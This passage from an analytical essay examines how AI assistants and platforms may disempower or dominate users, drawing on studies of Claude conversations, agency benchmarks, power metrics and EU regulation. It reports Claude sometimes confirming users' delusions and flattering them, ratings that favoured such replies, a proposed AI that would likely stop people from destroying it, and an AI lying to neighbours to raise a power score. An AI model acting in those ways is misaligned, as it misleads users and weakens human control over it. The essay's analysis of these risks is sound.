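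*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives practitioners a grid for rating separately how strongly a system changes behaviour and how much the consequences matter. Hardt and colleagues similarly describe performative power as potential for harm, and say that a regulator needs further arguments to show that the power does harm. A music app may be able to change half the songs people hear without harming them, while a much smaller shift in how people vote could decide an election.

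### What Claude's users hand over

*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of situational disempowerment in users' beliefs, value judgments and actions.

The study illustrates this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might instead get the facts right but pressure her into putting the economy first, when she cares more about the wildlife. Or she might know what she thinks but run out of time and let the assistant draft a public comment that doesn't express her view.

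The researchers could seldom tell what users really valued or what they did after closing the app, so they rated each conversation mainly for its *potential* to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. A doctor's relationship with a patient has similar potential, though most doctors don't abuse it, because the doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness.

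To protect users' privacy, AI models did nearly all the reading. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users wanted to do harm. A stronger version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential for distortion of | What a severe case involves | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% |
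| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

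The averages also hide large differences between topics. Software development made up about 40 percent of use, and fewer than 1 percent of those conversations had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The share was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 percent for healthcare and for society and culture. Ruth's conversations about her job offer and her sister are closer to the riskier topics.

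Claude distorted beliefs more often by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought, or by claiming to be certain about things nobody could know, than by inventing facts, which was rare. The most common subject was what other people thought or intended. For example, Ruth might ask whether her sister had meant to hurt her, and Claude would confidently say yes. In the worst cases, Claude told people who believed they were being followed that everyday events confirmed it, and they came back with more elaborate theories.

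Users usually asked for this guidance. They wanted the AI to tell them whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them, or exactly what to write, and they rarely objected to the answer. A few called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. Nobody at Anthropic was giving these people orders, so such cases don't fit the usual picture of domination.

### Regret, ratings and a rise over time

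Some conversations did contain signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions. In 0.018 percent, users had done something they seemed to recognise as against their values. Typically, they regretted sending a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude. They wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition.

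The people who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them. This fits the premise that people can't notice such changes from the inside, but the regretted messages are an exception. The sender of a message can learn from an angry reply that something went wrong, while someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may never get such clear feedback.

The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never go back and say so. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments in the main sample, but both users and researchers could easily miss such a change.

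To look for changes over time, they examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It rose partly because people talked more about personal matters, but it also rose within the riskiest topics.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual and could have other explanations. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also make fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people leave ratings because of them and conversations about personal troubles make up a larger share of those rated.

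Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had acted on false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only where there were signs, often expressions of regret, that a user's actions or value judgments had been distorted. In Oberman's model, an adviser builds reliance only if doing so earns it approval, and these ratings suggest that a real assistant could behave similarly.

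Whether this happens depends on how companies use such ratings in training. Developers train assistants using preference models, which are trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The researchers tested one such model by writing 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude and generating 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This kind of training may not make the problem worse, but it doesn't correct it either.

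The study covers only one company's product, and two of its four authors, including the lead, were at Anthropic. Claude rated its own conversations. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they couldn't track whether anyone's use became a habit over time.

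Being "disempowered" in the study's sense also differs from being unfree or dominated. A prisoner can be empowered within his situation, as the study defines it, if he understands it and acts on his own values, but Berlin would still call him unfree. A person who comes to false beliefs by talking to a model that nobody controls is disempowered in the study's sense, but nobody dominates him.

### Testing the assistant instead of the user

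Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, avoid the privacy problem by testing assistants on invented users. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willingly by acting in their environment, and test six behaviours that they think support it:

- asking clarifying questions when a request leaves out something important
- going along with the user's values instead of substituting others
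- correcting misinformation the user hasn't asked about
- leaving important life decisions to the user
- helping the user learn
- declining to become a partner, friend or professional adviser

One AI model writes the users' messages, and another scores each reply out of ten. In one test, a statistics student asked for help understanding a puzzling result without being told the answer. One assistant asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment, and scored ten. Another lost seven points for explaining the answer outright and more for other failings, and scored zero.

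Across 3,000 tests, the 25 models gave low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting users' values. In the tests of respect for values, a user might care deeply about something odd, such as palindromes, and have to choose between that and more money. A model lost marks if it persuaded the user to choose the money. The researchers chose odd values so that a model's moral objections wouldn't affect the result, but it is uncertain how well findings about palindromes apply to religion or family loyalty.

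Some of the benchmark's scoring is also open to dispute. An experienced user may want a quick answer based on sensible assumptions and find clarifying questions a nuisance. People who seek out an AI companion may think an assistant that agrees to be one is respecting their choice. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about agency, and advise against treating the benchmark as a ranking or a score to maximise. Its results also describe models from 2025 or earlier, which companies have since replaced.

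### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a number for a person's power that AI systems could be built to increase. It is roughly the number of different goals she could reach if she had them. For each possible goal g, let V(g) be the probability that she would reach it. Her power, in bits, is then

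W = log₂ Σ over g of V(g)²

If Ruth could certainly take the job in the other city and could certainly stay where she is, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, and her power over that choice is 1 bit. Now suppose her assistant describes the job so badly that she would manage to take it only half the time, even if it would suit her. The sum falls to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and her power to about 0.32 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives reliable options more weight than gambles. Her power falls even if she wants to stay, so, like Berlin's prisoner, she can't regain it by giving up on the option she has lost control over.

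*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) works out how a system that tried to increase this number would behave in simple situations. It wouldn't offer people more options than they could handle. If a person gave the wrong order one time in ten, it would ask for confirmation once before obeying, given certain assumptions about how much the delay matters. It would generally let people pause it, but would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help.

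To add up many people's power, they use a formula that favours those with the least. In its simplest setting, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing everything. But within one person's total, all goals have equal weight, so being able to choose a wallpaper counts as much as being able to leave a job. Pettit, by contrast, gives special weight to the basic liberties.

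The measure can also reward deception. Suppose two neighbours would each help clear a shared drive only if they expected the other to help. An AI could falsely tell each that the other had agreed. They would then clear the drive, so both would have more power by this measure, although *Who's in Charge?* would count their false beliefs as a loss. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the risk of manipulation and suggest a penalty for giving people false beliefs about each other.

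Heitzig and Potham calculate people's power from what the AI is expected to do. Someone who depended entirely on a reliably helpful AI would therefore score very well, as would the slave of a reliably kind master. To discourage such dependence, they suggest including in the system's calculations a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even against people. That would bring the measure closer to Oberman's guarantee, which assumes the worst adviser.

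So far, this is theory with toy examples. Applying it to real people would require a model of what they could do and how they would do it, and errors in that model could make them look more powerful than they are.

### Asking people how free they feel

Psychologists usually measure autonomy with questionnaires. People rate how much they agree with statements about, for example, feeling pressured or feeling free to decide how to live, and their ratings are combined into a score. Many of these questionnaires draw on self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic psychological need. In this theory, people are autonomous when they endorse what they do, even if they rely on help, so a woman who gladly follows her accountant's advice can score high.

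Low scores are worth taking seriously. A courier who reports that an app controls his working day is probably right, and he knows things about the job that click data would not reveal. High scores are harder to interpret because a questionnaire measures the same contentment that is in dispute. The people who wrote essays with a biased assistant, for example, would probably have reported feeling free, since most denied that it had influenced them.

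Researchers could learn more from questionnaires by asking the same people again after taking a tool away. Someone who felt free while using an assistant may answer differently after finding that she can't write to her patients without it.

### Cases that each measure would miss

| Measure | What it can detect | A case it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Performative power | Power a firm holds, used or unused | A company that would never risk a big change but can silence any one activist |
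| Search experiment | The immediate effect of particular rearrangements | A slow change in what people think is worth searching for |
| Claude conversations | Signs of possible or actual change in the person | A man who regrets sending a message but never tells Claude |
| HumanAgencyBench | How an assistant behaves in set situations | An assistant that flatters one user more and more over a year |
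| Heitzig and Potham's measure | What a person could achieve, given how the AI behaves | A person who depends on an AI that happens to be kind |
| Autonomy questionnaires | How free a person feels | A contented user whose opinions a feed has changed |

Suppose a developer makes its assistant slightly more cautious, and 50 more people in every 1,000 with a job offer decide to stay where they are. In each conversation, the assistant might ask good questions, list considerations on both sides and leave the decision to the user, so neither a classifier nor a benchmark would flag a problem. The users feel free and are grateful for the help. Only a comparison between people using the old version and people using the new one would reveal the change. An effect of this size means the developer has a performative power of at least 0.05.

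The same average would barely change when an assistant confirms the man's fear that he is being followed. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of Claude conversations. If a change to the model made all of them harmless, and each counted as a full unit of change, the average would move by only 0.00076. A regulator who looked for large averages would miss his case, but someone reading conversations for signs of delusion would find it quickly.

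None of these measures directly shows whether the firm has to answer to anyone, which is half of what domination means. The Commission's decision included British figures on the effect of moving a search result down two places, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found an effect of about the same size years after the fine. Google could evidently still redirect about as many clicks, but it had learned that one way of doing so could cost it billions. An investigator could account for this by excluding from F any change that the firm couldn't make with impunity. The resulting score would be closer to what Pettit means by domination, but calculating it would require legal analysis as well as data from a browser extension.

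## Telling domination from good service

Suppose Ruth's doctor and a health chatbot both tell her to keep moving and to see a physiotherapist if her back still hurts in six weeks, and she finds them equally reassuring. If one relationship is good service and the other is closer to domination, the difference must be in who can change the advice and what Ruth could do about it.

### Three pairs that feel alike

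A doctor can lose his licence, and his patients can sue him. Other doctors can read his notes, and his colleagues may notice if he starts recommending a useless treatment. A company that makes a chatbot can change the advice it gives millions of people about back pain in an afternoon, and may owe them little beyond its own terms of service. But the comparison doesn't always favour the doctor. The chatbot is available at any hour and leaves a written record of its advice, and the only doctor in a remote valley may have more unchecked power over a patient than a software company does.

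A librarian who displays a few novels by the door also decides what people notice, but every visitor sees the same display and can find everything else in the catalogue. A ranked feed shows each person a selection that nobody else sees, adjusted according to how long they looked at earlier items, with no catalogue of what it left out. Feeds could serve people better than they do. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, describes possible recommendation systems trained on what users endorse in the long term instead of what holds their attention now. Ruth might much prefer such a feed, but its owner could still go back to training it on attention.

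Two AI assistants might book Ruth the same physiotherapist on the same evening. One runs a downloaded model on her own computer, and the other runs on its maker's servers. Six months later, the maker may have started to favour clinics that pay it a commission, but the assistant on her computer will work as before unless she installs something new.

### Five tests and where they fail

The premises of the argument about platforms suggest what to look for in cases like these:

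- **Must the owner answer for changes?** This probes the premise that owners can change their systems at will.
- **Can the person leave with what they have built up?** This probes the premise that benefits and exit costs keep people in.
- **Would they accept the influence if someone explained it?** This probes the claim that the systems shape what people want and believe.
- **How do they fare in a trial period without the service?** This probes the claim that people come to rely on it.
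- **Can outsiders check?** This probes the premise that people can't notice the loss from the inside, by asking whether anyone else could.

No test examines the conceptual premise that power can dominate people even when it is not used. Someone who rejects that premise will only care whether an owner is answerable if the owner is likely to do something objectionable.

An owner answers for a change if the people affected, or others acting for them, can demand reasons and get it reversed. A retired geologist who emails 500 people a suggested walk every Sunday fails this test, since he can recommend whatever he likes, but he does not dominate his readers, who lose nothing by ignoring him. The test can also miss domination by an owner who consults people only when he chooses. Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, recalls that in December 2022 Elon Musk asked Twitter's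 users whether he should step down as its head and promised to abide by the result. More than 17 million people voted, 57.5 percent of them in favour, and he gave up the job the following year. He still owned the company, and users had a vote only because he had offered them one.

The exit test wrongly flags some good relationships. A woman who changes doctors after twenty years can take her file, but not her old doctor's sense of when she is really worried. She loses a lot, though he did nothing to trap her. Conversely, Ruth might move three years of memories to a rival assistant and never learn that it runs on the same company's model. Hoeksema argues more broadly that people who can easily switch may still depend on a set of commercial platforms that all compete for their attention. He thinks this may matter little for entertainment, but finds it alarming for knowledge and political debate.

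People can also object to an influence that does them no harm. A man who asks his pharmacy for reminders to take his pills might learn that it tried forty wordings on other patients and sent him the most effective one. He may feel experimented on, but he can switch the reminders off at any time. The explanation test is too lenient when the explanation comes from whoever exerted the influence. An assistant that has steered Ruth away from moving could show her an accurate list of the times she praised her town and omit her complaints about it. She would probably accept that explanation. An independent explanation would be a better test, but it wouldn't necessarily free her from the influence, since warnings about bias didn't protect people in the writing experiments.

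A trial month without a service can mislead people about whether it dominates them. A blind man who uses an assistant to read his mail will have a miserable month without it, much as a short-sighted woman would without her glasses, but that doesn't mean either of them is dominated. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma in which people either become overwhelmed by complex decisions or let others control how their choices are presented, so a bad month may just show how hard the decisions are. Even someone who enjoys a month without X's algorithm might still follow the accounts it led her to, as people in the feed experiment did.

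Outsiders can't read the messages on a well-encrypted messaging service, which is what its users want, but they should be able to inspect its software. The test for domination therefore has to apply to the system rather than to private conversations. Even then, inspection may achieve nothing, because a company could publish its ranking code, admit that it buries posts by its owner's critics, and carry on.

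Of these tests, answerability comes closest to what Pettit means by domination, and the exit test helps show how much an unanswerable owner's power matters. The geologist is free to recommend any walk he likes, but this is harmless because his readers can leave without losing anything. Explanations and trial periods reveal more about the user's condition, which can be bad even if nobody dominates her.

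### What European law requires

The European Union has written versions of several of these tests into law. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommendation systems use, and how users can change them. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling (predicting what a person wants from data about them). These large services must also give approved researchers access to data for studying risks to society.

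Only 0.2 percent of TikTok users use the option without profiling, according to an unnamed European Commission official cited in *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság that relays reporting by Politico. Nearly everyone may prefer the personalised feed, but some users may not know about the alternative, and it mostly offers generally popular videos. On X, about a quarter of the active users in the 2023 experiment were already using the chronological feed of accounts they followed. They weren't a representative sample, but the contrast suggests that a right to refuse profiling is more valuable when the alternative is a decent feed.

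The option to switch easily can protect people who never use it, because a platform's owner may behave better knowing they could. But TikTok has little reason to worry about users switching when only one in 500 has done so.

The European Commission challenged the personalised feed itself in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026. It describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which people who interact with videos about sadness or body image get more and more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* explains that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough. The Commission suggests that TikTok could stop using viewing time as a signal and make its controls easier to find. If the Commission is right, many people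 who try to train their feeds have less control than they think.

The case rests on a platform's duties to assess and reduce the risks its design creates. These duties make owners answer for a design even if no user can prove that it hurt them. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings also have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. Officials concentrated on mental health because they had the strongest evidence there, according to Világgazdaság. That focus fits the mixed evidence about how feeds affect people's politics.

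Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". The findings aren't final, but if the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It has now accused TikTok five times of breaking EU rules but hasn't fined it. Hamilton argues that state institutions can't hold such companies to account effectively, because the companies operate across borders and innovate quickly. The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view after opening this investigation in February 2024, which supports his point about speed. But a case can change a company's behaviour without a fine. In 2024, after the Commission opened proceedings, TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos, and made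 a binding promise not to bring it back.

Researchers' access to data has also caused conflict. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. Rules that let approved researchers request non-public data took effect only in October 2025, so it is early to judge what researchers will learn from them. The experiments on X's feed and Google's results relied on browser extensions and volunteers instead of such requests.

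Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required some of the largest technology companies to show choice screens, which ask people to pick a browser or search engine from a list. Several small browser makers reported more installations after Apple introduced its screen. The American experiment suggests that choice screens will have little effect on search, since hardly any of Google's users chose Bing unless they had first been paid to try it. A choice screen saves people the trouble of switching, but it doesn't tell them what the alternatives are like. The Act also gives users of the companies it covers a right to move their data to other services, which matters more for someone with years of photographs or messages than for someone choosing a search engine.

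### Agents that work for their users

An AI agent can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, such as comparing clinics and booking one. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect the companies that own platforms, or those trying to replace them, to control most agents unless somebody intervenes. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. They see today's platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves.

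A software agent that browses on a person's behalf could influence her more precisely than an advertisement can. Targeted advertising has a slight effect on huge numbers of people and is usually harmless to any one of them. After several years of learning about its user, an agent could know her as well as a close friend does, while serving a company that wants to sell her things. She would also have fewer chances to check its recommendations, because the agent would do the browsing for her.

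Kapoor and colleagues prefer "agent advocates", which act only for their users and run on the users' own devices or in encrypted private storage online. Such an agent could merge several feeds into one, or set up a group chat across different messaging services. An iPhone owner who dreads disrupting the family chat could then switch phones more easily. If she and a clinic each had their own agent, neither would depend on the goodwill of a company between them.

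To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues want governments to provide computing power and AI models that no platform owns, and to stop platforms from blocking other people's agents. They also propose open technical standards, and clearinghouses that would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion. They don't think the clearinghouses would turn into new platforms, since each would do just one job. That seems optimistic, because a clearinghouse that could refuse an agent's transactions would have a lot of power over the agent's owner, and somebody would have to check it too.

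Convenience is an obstacle, since hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots run by platforms even though others are available. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that a company might build a loyal agent and later change its mind, and that researchers are far from able to guarantee an agent's loyalty. They reply that agents can be more or less like advocates, and that it is worth making them as much like advocates as safety allows.

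Downloadable models solve part of the problem. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from people who loved it, but no company can easily take back a model that is already on Ruth's computer. This protects her from the model's maker, but not from relying on the model too much. An assistant that she fully controls could still flatter her, write all her difficult messages and leave her unable to write one herself. She would then do badly in a trial period without it, even though no one else controlled it.

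### Whether good design is enough

The philosophers Benjamin Lang and Matthieu Queloz disagree about advisers that an AI company would build around one person's values. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025), Lang prefers these to advisers based on a fixed creed, such as Stoicism. His adviser would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and advise her on how to narrow the gap. But people's hopes change. If a woman who is trying to give up meat wants to accept a meat dish from a generous host, she may be having a moment of weakness or revising her principles. Lang wants the adviser to work this out with her, challenging her without deciding for her. He thinks this should keep it from hijacking her values.

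Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, replies that reasoning together is poor protection when one side is so much stronger. He starts from Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which puts preventing the worst abuses of power ahead of achieving the greatest good. Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, quotes a passage in which Queloz imagines an adviser telling its user that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". The user can't match the adviser's memory, so she may give in even if the adviser is wrong. Queloz also fears that such advisers would turn injustices into projects for self-improvement. For example, an underpaid cleaner might get excellent help with her budget and never think of joining a union.

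Lang answers that strong evidence *should* be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives all told someone that her new attitude was out of character, she ought to take them seriously. The comparison is helpful, but the friends and relatives would have separate memories and different motives, whereas an adviser's 132 examples all come from one system, which also chose them. Lang's other comparison, with rereading one's own journals, fits better if the user can look through the whole record herself.

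To prevent outside control, Lang would let the adviser take in information only from its user once the two are paired. He believes this should rule out interference by companies or governments, except through the basic theories of logic, evidence and personal change that the adviser needs to work. That exception could be important because the developer chooses the theory of personal change, which helps determine whether the adviser treats Ruth's wish to move to another city as growth or as a passing mood. Lang suggests that developers might need to disclose such commitments.

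Lang also concedes that verifying whether a company has followed his blueprint is a separate and difficult problem, since a supposedly personal adviser could covertly promote someone else's values. This narrows his dispute with Queloz considerably. Lang describes an adviser that would be safe if its maker kept to the design, while Queloz is worried about what happens if the maker doesn't. Users who can't tell whether the maker has kept to the design need outsiders who can inspect the adviser and a maker that is accountable to someone.

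Queloz proposes that preventing domination should take priority, that the public should be able to contest the norms an adviser follows, and that advisers should recognise civic burdens that can't be tailored to each person. Lang agrees that preventing domination should take priority and supports letting the public contest the norms, though he has doubts about how far democratic control should go. He rejects building civic burdens into advisers, because an adviser that pushed political beliefs on its user would no longer be personal.

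### Who checks the regulators

Public control of algorithms could give users a worse master than the platform. A platform can suspend a user's account, but a state can also fine or imprison her. If ministers decided what feeds promote, a user who worded her posts to please them would fail Pettit's eyeball test, just as an activist who fears losing her account does.

Republicans apply the same standard to governments as to companies. In an article from Radboud University, Hoeksema says that people in the Netherlands are free because, in principle, they control government power. In practice, citizens' control over a regulator may be weak. Aytac, in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, thinks this control is too weak for governments to run feeds, because politicians would then control the public debate that is supposed to hold them to account.

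Aytac would instead give power over the algorithms of the largest social networks and search engines to Citizen Boards of Governance. A lottery would choose the members, adjusted so that each board resembles the population. The boards would be part of the companies' governance structures, hear opposing sides in public, recruit their own experts and make binding decisions. Nobody could campaign for a seat or seek re-election, which would make the boards harder for wealthy interests to capture than an elected body.

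It is less clear who would hold the boards to account. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that voters can't remove the members of such bodies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises small citizen assemblies in general for promising democracy without the struggle for power that politics involves. Hearing both sides in public partly answers this, because it invites campaigners to argue with the board. But a few dozen people who decide what millions see would still have a lot of power, even if they were chosen at random and served only briefly.

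In an earlier paper, Aytac suggested that the boards might represent a platform's users in each country, but the later proposal includes all citizens because they all have an interest in public debate. The later view seems better, since people can have a stake in a platform they don't use. Many of the students who didn't use TikTok, for example, would have paid to get their classmates off it.

Hoeksema wants to spread power among different kinds of owners. Competing companies would exist alongside public-service platforms and a digital commons of services that communities run themselves, such as Wikipedia. If a government turned its platform into a propaganda channel, people could go elsewhere, and the public and community platforms would likewise limit what companies could get away with. Citizens would have to make an effort and sometimes accept a less convenient service, though Hoeksema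 argues that only some of them need to build and maintain the alternatives. He admits that his thesis largely leaves out domination by the state and assumes legitimate governments, so his mixture of owners is at best a partial answer to the objection.

Regulators are also easier to check when the law leaves them less to decide. An official enforcing a rule that every large platform must offer a feed without profiling has little chance to favour a political party, but one with the power to order "healthier" recommendations would have plenty. The Commission's case against TikTok falls somewhere in between. Its proposal that TikTok stop using viewing time doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, but it rests on a broad duty to reduce risks to society, which a less scrupulous regulator could stretch. Unlike Ruth when TikTok changes her feed, TikTok can reply before the Commission decides and challenge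 the decision in court afterwards.
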